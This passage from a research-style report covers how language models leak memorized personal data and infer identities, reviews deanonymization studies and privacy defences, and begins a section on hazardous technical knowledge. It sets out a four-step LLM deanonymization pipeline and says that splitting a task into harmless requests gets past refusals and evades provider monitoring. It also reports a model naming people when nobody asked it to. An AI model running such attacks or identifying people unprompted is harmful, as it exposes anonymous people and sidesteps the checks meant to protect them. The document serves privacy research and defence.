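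Models kept memorizing after they had stopped improving on new examples, and memorization levelled off only after about ten times as many passes through the data as it took to reach the best performance. Models memorized more with smaller datasets and with higher learning rates, which make each adjustment to the weights larger. Model size had no consistent effect if training stopped when performance was best. This is consistent with the finding about pretraining, since it concerns a different stage and mostly models with a billion parameters or fewer.

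One of these experiments shows when a model memorizes an answer instead of working it out. Each invented applicant had a portal number calculated from details in the application, using a rule the text never stated. The model learned a simple rule within a few passes and memorized almost none of the numbers. If the rule was too hard to learn, the model could improve only by linking each number to the applicant's name and ID, as it must with real phone numbers.

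Stopping training early prevents much of this memorization, but Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that it helps least with rare, unpredictable details in otherwise predictable text. Most personal data fits this description. For example, a job application follows a familiar format, but the applicant's phone number appears nowhere else.

How much memorized text a model reveals also depends on the form of the prompt. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (Wang and Asokan, 2026) tested diffusion language models, which can fill gaps anywhere in a text instead of writing only from left to right. The models were fine-tuned for five passes on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron. An attacker who had copies of the emails with the personal details blacked out could use the models to recover 2.5 to 4.5 times as many of those details as an attacker who had only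 the text before them. One of the models, LLaDA-8B, filled in 40.5% of the email addresses. A conventional model of similar size recovered 35.9% from the preceding text, but it did better with a method that also used the text afterwards.

### Text that appears only once or twice

A famous novel like *Harry Potter* appears online in many copies and quotations, while a private person's address may be on only one page. Across training text in general, memorization is much less common than the results for famous books might suggest. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences in their training data.

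*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes a measure, proposed by Carlini and colleagues, that accounts for rarity by counting how many training documents contain an extracted passage. Repeating a phrase found in thousands of documents harms nobody, but a model that repeats a name and phone number found in only one may have exposed someone. Even if a passage's exact wording appears only once, close variants may appear elsewhere in the data, so it is hard to be sure that a model memorized something after seeing it only once.

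The 50-token test also works poorly for short details. Researchers insist on long matches because short runs of ordinary prose are easy to guess. A phone number is only a few tokens long, but it is almost impossible to guess. If a model produces the right number for the right person, that is strong evidence of memorization, provided the prompt didn't contain the number and the model didn't need too many attempts. Evaluators who count only long passages would miss this kind of leak.

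Mireshghallah and Li call word-for-word leakage of pretraining data "overrated". They argue that it poses no significant privacy, security or copyright risk, especially for data that appeared fewer than four times in training. Developers now pretrain on large, varied collections and go over them only a few times, so a model has little opportunity to memorize any one document. They also cite Huang and colleagues' finding that exact extraction usually requires a lot of repetition.

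Ahmed and colleagues conclude that commercial models remain at risk of extraction despite their safeguards, and Cooper writes that some models memorize "enormous amounts" of copyrighted text. These findings are strong evidence against the claim that pretraining leakage poses no copyright risk, at least for popular books. We can infer much less about privacy from them, because those books appeared in the training data far more than three times.

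The two sides of the dispute overlap. Mireshghallah also co-wrote *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which argues that commercial models still hold large amounts of pretraining text, and Cooper objects that the paper exaggerates how much. Both sides accept that models memorize some text and that fine-tuning deserves attention. They disagree more about how to measure memorization and which harms matter most.

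One reason not to dismiss pretraining leakage altogether is that a failed extraction doesn't show that a text is absent from the weights. Cooper and colleagues stress that their test limits false alarms but doesn't measure how much memorized text it misses. A better prompt or further fine-tuning may recover text that an earlier attempt did not.

Sensitive data is also often repeated. Mireshghallah and Li themselves cite a search of a December 2024 web archive, of the kind developers use for pretraining, that found about 12,000 working passwords and access keys, 63% of which appeared on more than one page. Contact details can spread in the same way when directory sites copy one another, and the person concerned may not know how many copies exist.

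Mireshghallah and Li are probably right that a detail that really appeared only once in pretraining is unlikely to leak word for word. The plumber whose number was on one old website is at less risk from extraction than a patient whose records a clinic uses repeatedly to fine-tune a model.

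## How models infer personal facts and identities

A model can infer where someone lives from some of their writing in the prompt and general knowledge of the world, without having memorized anything they wrote. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive study of this ability. In one of its examples, a commuter complains online about an intersection where they always get stuck waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, a city known for that traffic manoeuvre.

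### Guessing facts from ordinary remarks

Staab and colleagues collected 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. They read the profiles themselves and noted up to eight attributes for each author: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. They then gave the comments to nine models and asked for three guesses per attribute.

GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' label 85.5% of the time, and at least one of its three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and place of birth (92.7%) and worst on income (62.5%). It scored 86.2% on location, which it had to name without a list of options. The smallest model, Llama-2 7B, scored 51% overall.

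GPT-4's 86% figure for location applies to a selected set of profiles, not to Reddit users in general. The researchers chose forums where people tend to reveal personal details, and they scored only the attributes that they could infer themselves with reasonable confidence. Fewer than half of the profiles had a location label. The labels are also human inferences rather than confirmed facts, although two labellers who covered the same profiles agreed on 222 of 246 attributes.

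Staab and colleagues checked for memorization by running a version of the standard extraction test on 720 longer comments. The models reproduced only widely copied material, such as well-known web addresses and two old jokes, so they probably inferred the attributes rather than recalling them from memorized comments.

Models still rely on recalled facts when they infer personal details. The researchers rated each label's difficulty from 1 to 5. Level 4 labels often required them to search the web, for example for a local drink, but took less reasoning than level 3 labels. GPT-4 scored 84.2% at level 4 and 77.9% at level 3, presumably because it already knew many of the facts that people had to look up.

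An invented example shows how harmless remarks can reveal which city someone lives in. Over several months, an anonymous woman mentions that she takes the tram to work, that some colleagues drive in from France and others from Germany, and that on hot evenings she puts her clothes in a waterproof bag and floats home down the river. Hundreds of cities have trams, but only a few, including Basel and Luxembourg, attract commuters from both France and Germany. People float home in summer in several Swiss cities, including Basel and Bern, but only Basel fits all three remarks.

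The model must have stored facts about these cities, but it does not need to have read anything about the woman. Further remarks can narrow the search from a city to a person. Basel has roughly 180,000 inhabitants, perhaps 15,000 of them women in their thirties. If she also mentions that she treats horses for a living, only a handful of people may fit.

### What agents and photographs add

Staab and colleagues gave the model a prepared set of comments and a list of attributes to guess. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, built a system called AutoProfiler that needs neither. One agent plans the work, another fetches a user's posts in batches of ten, a third extracts personal details, and a fourth resolves contradictions. When one user worried about fitting into a Miata, a small sports car, the system used that as a clue to his height.

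On a benchmark of invented users, AutoProfiler raised GPT-4's accuracy at inferring occupation from 73.9% with the earlier method to 95.4%, and at inferring age from 69.4% to 80.6%. With GPT-5, it reached 97.5% on occupation.

In another test, the researchers masked names, places and numbers in the tweets of verified public figures. AutoProfiler inferred a profile from the remaining text, and GPT-4 correctly named the person for 92% of the accounts. The researchers explicitly allowed GPT-4 to use its memorized knowledge of public figures, so it could recall a name that fit the inferred profile. This wouldn't work for someone the model had never read about. For ordinary people, an attacker can use a directory instead. The researchers took the ten Reddit users with the most identifying profiles and entered their inferred attributes into LinkedIn's search filters. This left fewer than five candidates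 for each user, and only one candidate for one of them.

According to earlier studies described in *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026), models can also infer location, social status and lifestyle from innocuous photographs, and can build a more detailed profile from several photographs together. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) introduced a dataset of thousands of annotated photos to measure this kind of profiling. *MultiPriv* (2025) tested more than 50 models that handle both images and text, and concluded that reasoning, not perception alone, is the main source of the privacy risk. A model can read a school's name on a jumper by perception alone, but it has to reason to connect the jumper to a street sign in another picture and work out where the family lives.

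### From a profile to a name

Deanonymization links an anonymous account to a real identity or to another account. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, mostly on people who had already revealed the link. They removed the link and checked whether a model could recover it.

Their first test involved 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarized each user's posts and removed names, account handles and personal web addresses. An agent with web search then tried to identify the person. It named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. Its precision, the share of the names it gave that were right, was therefore 90%. The agent did worse with 36 Reddit users who had asked for career advice, identifying nine of them.

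Lermen and colleagues also tried the agent on people whose identities they didn't know. The AI company Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. For the 33 who discussed their past research, the agent proposed 11 names, and the researchers judged nine correct after checking by hand. These scientists were unusually easy to identify because a description of a research project can lead to a published paper. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) examined all 1,250 interviews in the collection, which also covered other professions, and verified matches for 43 (3.4%).

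A web agent's success is hard to analyse because it depends partly on the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second attack with separate steps. They started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. To limit misuse, they did not release their code.

1. Extract clues. A language model condenses each LinkedIn profile, and each Hacker News user's posts, into a short biography.
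2. Search for candidates. Software converts each biography into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. It then selects the 100 accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile.
3. Reason over the shortlist. A cheap model picks the likeliest account or rejects them all, and a stronger model, GPT-5.2, compares the chosen account with the profile.
4. Calibrate confidence. GPT-5.2 scores how sure it is, and the attacker discards matches below a chosen score. A stricter cutoff leaves fewer matches, but more of them are right.

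The table gives the share of people the attack correctly identified when the cutoff was set to reach a given precision. (Statisticians call this share "recall", which has nothing to do with recalling stored text.)

| Method | Identified at 90% precision | Identified at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older matching method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search and reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
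| Search and reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the reasoning step raised the share from 4.4% to 45.1%, but it also changed how the attack measured confidence. The search-only version used the gap between the closest and second-closest accounts, while the version with reasoning used GPT-5.2's own score. A poor confidence measure matters most when the cutoff is strict, because the attacker has to discard many correct matches to remove a few wrong ones. Some of the gain therefore came from better judging which matches to trust rather than from finding more of them. At 90% precision, where the cutoff is looser, reasoning only about doubled the share.

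Reasoning also can't identify the right person if they aren't among the candidates. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, had an agent list 20 possible authors for each of 1,000 news articles. The list included the true author only 1.2% of the time when the agent used web search and the model's own knowledge, compared with 78.1% with a prepared database of journalists and their work. Wen and Li found that once the right person appeared in an agent's search results, the agent named them in over 88% of cases.

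People who have written more are also easier to identify. In another test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match users of Reddit's main film forum with their own activity in smaller film forums, using only their opinions of films. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

### When most targets have no match

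Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests probably overstate how well the attack would work in practice. People who link their accounts publicly may not care much about anonymity, and their posts may give away more even after a model has removed the obvious identifiers. In the tests that split one Reddit account in two, the halves are likely to resemble each other more than someone's public account resembles their secret one.

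They argue, however, that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real attacks. Even if it does, precision can still collapse, because it also depends on how many targets have a match among the candidates at all. Their formula shows how:

Precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of targets who have a match. Among those targets, T is the share the attack identifies correctly, and M is the share it matches to the wrong account. F is the share of targets without a match for whom the attack still names someone.

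Suppose that T is 50% and that M and F are both 1%. These are invented figures for an attack on 10,000 people:

| Targets who have a match | Correct names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 83% |
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| 10 | 5 | 100 | 5% |

The attack makes the same number of mistakes in every row, but it names fewer people correctly further down the table. In the LinkedIn test every person had a match, as in the top row. An employer comparing an anonymous review by a current employee with its staff list is in much the same position. Someone comparing thousands of random forum accounts with that list is closer to the bottom row.

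An attacker can compensate by raising the cutoff. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one Reddit account in 10,000 had a match, their attack could still find about 9% of the matches at 90% precision. That would require the attack to wrongly name someone for only about one in a million accounts without a match. The experiment included only 5,000 such accounts, far too few to establish so low a rate, so the 9% figure is closer to a guess than a measurement. Even if the attack had made no mistakes on those accounts, its true error rate could be hundreds of times higher than one in a million.

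### Did the models remember the posts?

Posts from Reddit and Hacker News are probably in most models' training data, so the models might have memorized who wrote them. Lermen and colleagues respond that memorization alone can't explain why results improved with more reasoning effort. They also argue that the threat to privacy remains even if memorization helps.

The evidence about effort is mixed. In the film test, high effort identified a larger share of users than low effort at every level of precision, including 8.5% versus 5.2% at 90% precision and 2.8% versus 1.4% at 99%. In the LinkedIn test, high effort made a significant difference only at 99% precision.

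More effort could also help a model use what it has memorized, for instance by giving it time to recall more facts about a candidate. Lermen and colleagues suspect that LinkedIn profiles are mostly absent from training data, but a model may have seen the public pages where the Hacker News users had posted their LinkedIn addresses. The comparison therefore shows that reasoning contributed, but it doesn't measure how much memory contributed.

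Memorization is less likely to explain the results of a test by Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. They took the film ratings of 1,000 anonymous Netflix customers from a well-known public dataset. For each customer, they copied a few ratings, randomly altered the scores and dates, and asked an agent without web access to find the matching record. Given only two ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time. The dataset may have been in GPT-5's training data, but the altered ratings were new, and the agent had to compare them with the records it was given.

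Wen and Li measured the contribution of memory more directly. They generated 822 interviews based on public information about real people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit, removed the names, and then ran four models with and without web search. Without search, three models still identified between 15% and 28% of the people. The models must have stored something about these people, but they also had to infer which person fitted an interview they had never seen. Search improved the results of all four models. Kimi K3 confidently named the right person in roughly three times as many interviews with search as without.

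Recognizing a writer by style also combines memory and inference. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes how Claude Opus 4.7 identified her from her writing. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that the passages were unpublished and about 150 words long, and that the model named her every time. The model can't have memorized those passages, but it had probably trained on many of her articles. A Semafor journalist got the same result with part of his 2019 book. This is weaker evidence, because the book may have been in the training data.

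The model could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names. *claude knows who you are* reports that it recognized some lesser-known bloggers but failed to name one of them when given a much shorter passage. Mills concludes in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* that this kind of identification threatens well-known writers but not most people. That seems right for recognition by style alone, but an unknown person can still reveal their identity through what they write about, as the woman in Basel did.

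Lermen and colleagues' second reply is right about the harm. As Solove argues, it is the same for the person whatever the source. But the source matters for predicting who is at risk. If models rely heavily on memory, results from old Reddit posts will overstate the danger to someone who opens a new account or writes only on a private forum. Lermen and colleagues accept that the threat would be smaller for platforms that developers leave out of training data. If models rely mostly on reasoning and search, leaving those platforms out would help much less.

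### Cheaper more than cleverer

A patient person could already do much of what these systems do. Staab and colleagues spent about 112 hours labelling their 520 profiles, and valued that work at roughly $2,250. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20. At the same rates, a million profiles would take one person more than a century of full-time work and cost over $4 million. GPT-4 could finish them in about five weeks for less than $40,000, with only eight requests running at a time.

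Other researchers report similar savings. AutoProfiler took about 30 seconds per person, while a human profiler needed about an hour. Lermen and colleagues' web agent cost $1 to $4 per person, and they stress that it relied on clues a skilled investigator would also recognize.

The Netflix test suggests the same thing. Given eight ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 99.0% of the time, compared with 98.8% for a matching method based on one that two researchers designed by hand in 2008. The main difference was that GPT-5 needed only general instructions in plain English. Given two ratings, GPT-5 beat the matching method, which scored at most 60.2%, but another model, Claude 4.5, scored 53.3%.

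Models have some advantages besides cost. The older method needs data in tables, and it identified almost nobody in the LinkedIn test, where the clues were in ordinary prose. GPT-4 also inferred many of the 51 attributes that Staab and colleagues' labellers could work out only from the names of the forums, which the model did not see. These gains over what a determined investigator could do are still modest compared with the enormous fall in cost.

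Identifying an anonymous person used to take enough time and money to deter most people. Few would spend days finding out who wrote a rude restaurant review, but many might pay $4. An attacker no longer needs much expertise, and a model may identify someone even when nobody asks it to. Ko and colleagues gave agents an anonymized record and a second source containing names, then asked for a harmless analysis without mentioning identification. In one set of these tests, Claude 4.5 still linked the record to the right person in 16 of 20 cases.

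### When the model is wrong

When a model can guess identities with little effort, it can also easily name the wrong person. In the first Hacker News test, the agent attributed 25 people's posts to somebody else. If those posts had criticized an employer or described a crime, an innocent person could have faced the consequences.

Errors are more common when nobody filters the guesses. In Wen and Li's tests, the six strongest set-ups with web search got between 18% and 45% of their names right. Among the names that the models marked as high-confidence, between 89% and 97% were right. But a suspicious colleague who asks a chatbot once may not check how confident it is, and confidence isn't always a good guide. DeepSeek-V4 Flash got 99% of the names in its highest confidence category right when it had web search, but only 55% when it didn't.

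The model's explanation may not help anyone notice that it has named the wrong person. Piper found that Claude gave odd and incoherent reasons even when it named her correctly, so how plausible an explanation is isn't good evidence of whether the name is right.

Mistakes about attributes can do harm too. GPT-4's first guess at income did not match the label more than a third of the time, and a landlord who relied on such guesses would turn away tenants who could afford the rent. A false inference is also hard to correct, because there is no source page to point to. If a model wrongly describes someone as pregnant or ill, that person may have to reveal real medical details to disprove it.

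## Which privacy protections stop extraction and which stop inference

To keep a model from reciting someone's phone number, a developer can change the training text, the training method, or the text that reaches the user. These changes do little to protect the woman in Basel, because her posts reach the model through the prompt. Protecting her means changing what she publishes, what a model will do with it, or how easily a stranger can collect it.

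### Cleaning the training text

Models memorize repeated text far more readily than text they see once, so developers delete duplicates before training. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that a model generates a sequence that appears ten times in its training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appears once. Methods for detecting memorized text also did little better than chance on sequences without duplicates.

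Deduplication still leaves one copy of each duplicated text, including text that should never have been in the training data. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) warns that deduplication does not remove bank passwords or medical records.

Developers can search for such details, for instance by looking for anything shaped like an email address, and delete them before training so that the model can't memorize them. But these searches miss some details, and a hospital may need to keep others for the model to be useful. Deleting a passage also doesn't always keep a model from producing it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers listed passages that a model could complete word for word, removed every training sequence that overlapped with them, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could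 still complete some of the passages, presumably by drawing on inexact copies left in the training data and on predictable patterns.

### The onion effect

*The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) found that deleting the records a model exposes most, then retraining it, leaves other people's records more exposed than before.

Carlini and colleagues tested membership inference, an attack that tries to guess whether a given record was in the training data, on image classifiers. They ranked 50,000 training images by how often the attack succeeded on them, removed the 5,000 most exposed and retrained. The attack had originally identified 1.5% of the training images at a false alarm rate of 0.01%. If the remaining images had stayed as safe as before, it should have identified only 0.1% of them after retraining, but it identified 0.6%. Removing 5,000 random images made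 almost no difference, so the smaller dataset doesn't explain the result. The researchers think that once the oddest images are gone, the next oddest become outliers.

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found the same effect in a language model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted real email addresses, each exactly once. They ran 25,000 prompts, deleted every address that came out, and fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining text. When they reran the prompts, new addresses came out. After four rounds the same prompts produced no more addresses, though other prompts might have. The newly exposed addresses had already been easier for the original model to predict than those that never came out, so they were probably close to extractable from the start.

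Adding data can also expose people. When Borkar and colleagues doubled the number of addresses in the fine-tuning data, the number they could extract rose from 57 to 283. In other runs, 177 addresses became extractable only some time after the model had trained on them. Most of these depended on later text that contained similar names. When the researchers removed that text and repeated the training, only 10 of the 177 became extractable.

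Deleting one person's data can therefore raise the risk for someone who never requested deletion. A company that honours such requests would need to test the model again after each round of deletions, and a clean result would hold only until the data next changed.

### Filtering the output

An output filter checks a model's text before it reaches the user, without changing the model itself. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, built one that checks each token before the model adds it. If the token would complete a run of, for example, ten tokens that also appears in the training data, the model has to pick a different one. For a training set of 800 gigabytes, the filter took up 1.6 gigabytes.

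The filter is that small because it stores only runs of text that occur more than once, so a home address that appears on a single page would get through. Covering every run would take 40.5 gigabytes, which a large company could easily store.

Even a complete filter for exact copies misses near-copies. When Ippolito and colleagues blocked exact copies, models produced versions with a misspelling or with "&" in place of "and". GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had a filter that blocked matches of about 150 characters. The filter stopped Copilot from reproducing a well-known square-root routine from the video game *Quake*, but Copilot still wrote it when the prompt used French variable names. The measured rate of memorization was up to twice as high when near-copies were counted, although the similarity score used to count them may include some texts that a reader wouldn't call copies.

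Short personal details are especially hard to filter this way. If a model puts a memorized phone number in a newly worded sentence, there is no long run of matching text. A filter that looked for much shorter runs would block ordinary phrases. An inferred fact, such as a home city the person never mentioned, has no matching text to find.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, D a dataset, and D′ the same dataset with one record added or removed. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results:

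Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely any result can become when one record is included in the training data. This limit also applies to anything an attacker does with the finished model, however many prompts they use. A smaller epsilon means more privacy and usually a less accurate model. Delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit fails.

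Suppose an attacker has one chance in 10 billion of guessing a patient's ten-digit phone number, and one in 20 of guessing the diagnosis, from a model that never saw the patient's record. If the model does train on the record, and we ignore δ, these are the highest chances that the guarantee permits:

| ε | Largest increase (e^ε) | Phone number | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1 in 10 billion | 5.5% |
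| 2 | 7.4 times | 7.4 in 10 billion | 37% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 1 in 3.4 million | No useful limit |

A moderate epsilon can protect a secret that is hard to guess, but it guarantees almost no protection for one with few possible values. These guarantees are upper bounds on leakage, and real leaks may be much smaller.

To meet the guarantee, developers usually calculate how each record would change the weights, shrink any change above a fixed size, and add random noise to the total. The noise hides any single record's contribution, and it also tends to keep the model from learning facts that appear in only a few records.

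Google trained VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model, with differential privacy from the start. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, report an epsilon of at most 2. They ran the standard 50-token extraction test on about a million training passages and found no memorization, even when they counted near matches. Every Gemma model they tested that was trained without differential privacy had memorized some text.

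The guarantee covers stretches of 1,024 tokens, not people. Google drew more heavily on some sources than others, so a single document could enter the training data up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. If a phone number appears in two stretches, the factor of 7.4 applies twice and becomes about 55. If it appears in seven, the factor exceeds a million. So a developer who uses differential privacy still has reason to remove duplicates.

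VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, performs about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. It scored 11.2% on trivia questions, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, but the gap was much smaller on questions about everyday social situations (46.2% versus 49.3%, where guessing would score about 33%). Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so differential privacy doesn't explain the whole gap, but the pattern fits Feldman's argument that models need memorization for rare cases.

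A model that hasn't learned a fact may generate a false one. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an older model on Wikipedia articles, some of them about AI products that postdated its pretraining, and then had it write articles on those subjects. An automated check found 37.7% of its claims correct after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after fine-tuning with differential privacy at an epsilon of 8, compared with 32.9% before any fine-tuning. At that privacy setting, the model had learned nothing measurable about the new subjects but still wrote about them. A medical model trained this way might output a false diagnosis for a patient while keeping the real one private.

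### Differential privacy in fine-tuning

Most organizations adapt an existing model and can apply differential privacy only to their own data. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) measures how well this protects against membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was used to adapt the model. If a clinic fine-tunes a model only on the records of HIV patients, learning that someone's record was included reveals the diagnosis. In the table, 0.5 means the attacker does no better than guessing, and 1 means the attacker perfectly separates the records that were included from those that were not.

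| Fine-tuning data | No differential privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the pretraining data | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Different from the pretraining data | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

Data similar to the pretraining data leaked about as much whether or not the model had seen it in pretraining. LoRA, which trains about a million added weights instead of the model's full billion, generally leaked the least. Marek and colleagues conclude that organizations need an epsilon below 0.1 for effective protection.

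That advice assumes a capable attacker, since the scores come from one who trains a comparable model on other records from the same private collection. An attacker who had only the original pretrained model for comparison scored between 0.51 and 0.55 on average at an epsilon of 8. A hospital that publishes its model's weights should probably plan for the stronger attack, but a small firm that uses its model internally may not need to.

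Differentially private fine-tuning also does little to protect what the model memorized earlier. With most methods, models could still recite nearly all their memorized pretraining passages afterward. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose a way to limit memorization during fine-tuning. They split the records in half, train a reference model on one half, and train the main model on the other. Whenever the main model predicts a token much better than the reference model does, training penalizes it. Both models can learn the usual format of a job application, but only one sees a particular applicant's phone number, so the penalty falls mainly on the number. On student essays and clinical cases, this brought memorization close to the level of a model that had never seen the records, with little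 loss of performance, while differential privacy removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning. However, the penalty doesn't provide a guarantee comparable to that of differential privacy, so an attack that nobody has tried might still succeed.

### Why differential privacy does not stop inference

Dwork and Roth (2013), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give the example of a medical study that finds smoking causes cancer. If an insurer who knows that a certain man smokes raises his premiums as a result, the study has harmed him, although it may also help him by persuading him to quit. But the effect on him is the same whether or not he took part, so Dwork and Roth do not count it as a leak of his information. Differential privacy is meant to let researchers reach conclusions like this one without exposing the participants.

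A language model that infers personal facts is like the study. It has learned from many texts that people in Basel float home down the river, and removing any one of those texts would change almost nothing. The user supplies the facts about the individual, just as the insurer already knew that the man smoked. A model trained with strict differential privacy could therefore still name the woman's city. It might do so less often if the noise kept it from learning some local facts, but it would then also be worse at answering harmless questions about Basel.

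Dwork and Roth point out that differential privacy defeats attempts to match database records with outside sources. It does so by giving people noisy answers about the records instead of the records themselves. An online forum can't work that way, because its users come to read the posts.

### Rewriting text to remove clues

People can remove the clues before they post. Ordinary anonymization software looks for names, addresses and numbers, so it would leave the Melbourne commuter's "hook turn" untouched. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) uses a model's ability to infer personal facts to decide what needs changing. The model might infer Melbourne from the phrase and change the complaint to "I always get stuck waiting to turn at this intersection".

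Staab and colleagues tested the method with 13 models on real and invented online texts. It protected personal facts better than commercial anonymizers did and kept the text more useful. Participants in a 50-person study consistently preferred the model's versions.

Rewriting works less well when the clue is the point of the post. The commuter can't ask for a better route across Melbourne without mentioning Melbourne. Clues also add up across posts, as they did for the woman in Basel, so a tool that checks each post separately may approve all of them. Lermen and colleagues note that text anonymized by a model still retains some traces of meaning that an attacker can use. Anyone who uses a commercial chatbot to rewrite a post also has to send it the original text. Mireshghallah and Li recommend tools that remove unnecessary personal data locally, before it reaches the provider.

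### Refusals, monitoring and access limits

A model can refuse a direct request to identify an anonymous writer, but an attack divided into ordinary tasks is much harder to refuse. Recruiters ask models to summarize careers, and librarians ask which catalogue entries describe the same author. An attacker's requests to summarize and rank can look like these. Only the purpose connecting the attacker's requests is harmful, and a model that sees one request at a time cannot detect it. Refusing every such request would prevent people from using the model for a lot of normal work.

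Lermen and colleagues cite an earlier study that identified six of 24 scientists after getting past a model's safeguards by splitting up the task. They don't report how often their own agent refused to name a scientist and how often it was unsure, so we can't tell from their test how much refusals help.

Database researchers met a similar problem long before chatbots. Dwork and Roth describe someone who asks how many people in a medical database have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. Each answer is harmless alone, but subtracting one from the other reveals whether X has the trait. Checking for every harmful combination of questions can be computationally infeasible, and refusing to answer may itself reveal information.

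Providers can do somewhat better by monitoring all the requests from an account. But an attacker can divide the work between companies, or run an open-weight model on a private computer, where no provider can monitor it. Monitoring also requires companies to keep more of their users' chats, which could leak. According to Mireshghallah and Li, in 2025 Anthropic kept prompts for up to two years if its safety systems had flagged them.

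Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can reliably block these attacks. They suggest that platforms detect automated scraping, restrict bulk exports and limit how quickly software can download posts. These measures could help a good deal because an attacker needs a list of candidates that includes the right person, as the test on journalists' articles showed. But they won't stop someone who copies one person's posts by hand, and they won't affect archives that people have already downloaded. Lermen and colleagues did not test how much these measures would help.

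| Protection | Effect on extraction | Effect on inference | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | Large reduction | None | Leaves one copy of each secret |
| Stripping personal details before training | Protects most details that it catches | Very little | Misses some details and can expose others |
| Blocking exact matches | Stops long exact copies | None | Lets near-copies and short details through |
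| Differential privacy | Strong when ε is low | None intended | Costs factual knowledge and protects repeated data less |
| Penalty during fine-tuning | Strong in early tests | None intended | Has no formal guarantee |
| Rewriting posts | Keeps removed details out of later training data | Good in tests | Clues add up across posts |
| Refusals | Partial | Partial | Attackers can split up the task |
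| Monitoring by providers | Can reveal repeated attempts | Can reveal repeated attempts | Misses private models and requires storing chats |
| Limits on bulk access | Can keep posts out of training data | Probably hinders mass searches | Does little for a single chosen target |

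## Hazardous technical knowledge, from stored facts to new designs

A leaked phone number can harm someone as soon as a stranger reads it, but a hazardous technical fact rarely can, because an attacker still has to complete many steps before hurting anyone. How dangerous a model is depends on how many of those steps it can help with, and some kinds of help rely on recall much more than others.

A model could give a baker four levels of help. It could repeat the oven temperature from a well-known recipe. It could combine advice from a dozen books into a plan for baking rye bread in a gas oven at high altitude, which none of the books covers. It could troubleshoot a collapsed loaf from a photo and the baker's account of what they did. Or it could discover something, such as a way to make dough rise that nobody has described.

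| Level of help | What the model recalls | What it infers | How researchers test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a published fact | Nearly the whole answer | Almost nothing | Multiple-choice questions about facts |
| Combining scattered facts | Many separate facts | Which facts fit together, and in what order | Plans that experts grade |
| Troubleshooting a failed attempt | Common causes of failure | Which cause fits this case | Questions about failed experiments, and laboratory trials |
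| Finding something new | Background knowledge | The decisive step | Problems whose answers nobody has published |

A model with web search can use retrieval in place of recall at any level. The levels also overlap, since a model can troubleshoot by recall alone if someone once described the same collapsed loaf on a forum. Once someone publishes a discovery, it becomes an ordinary fact that a later model may only need to recall. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, point out that finding and exploiting a flaw in a valuable target can take attackers years, but the attack becomes widely available once someone packages it as a tool.

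### Testing knowledge and testing troubleshooting

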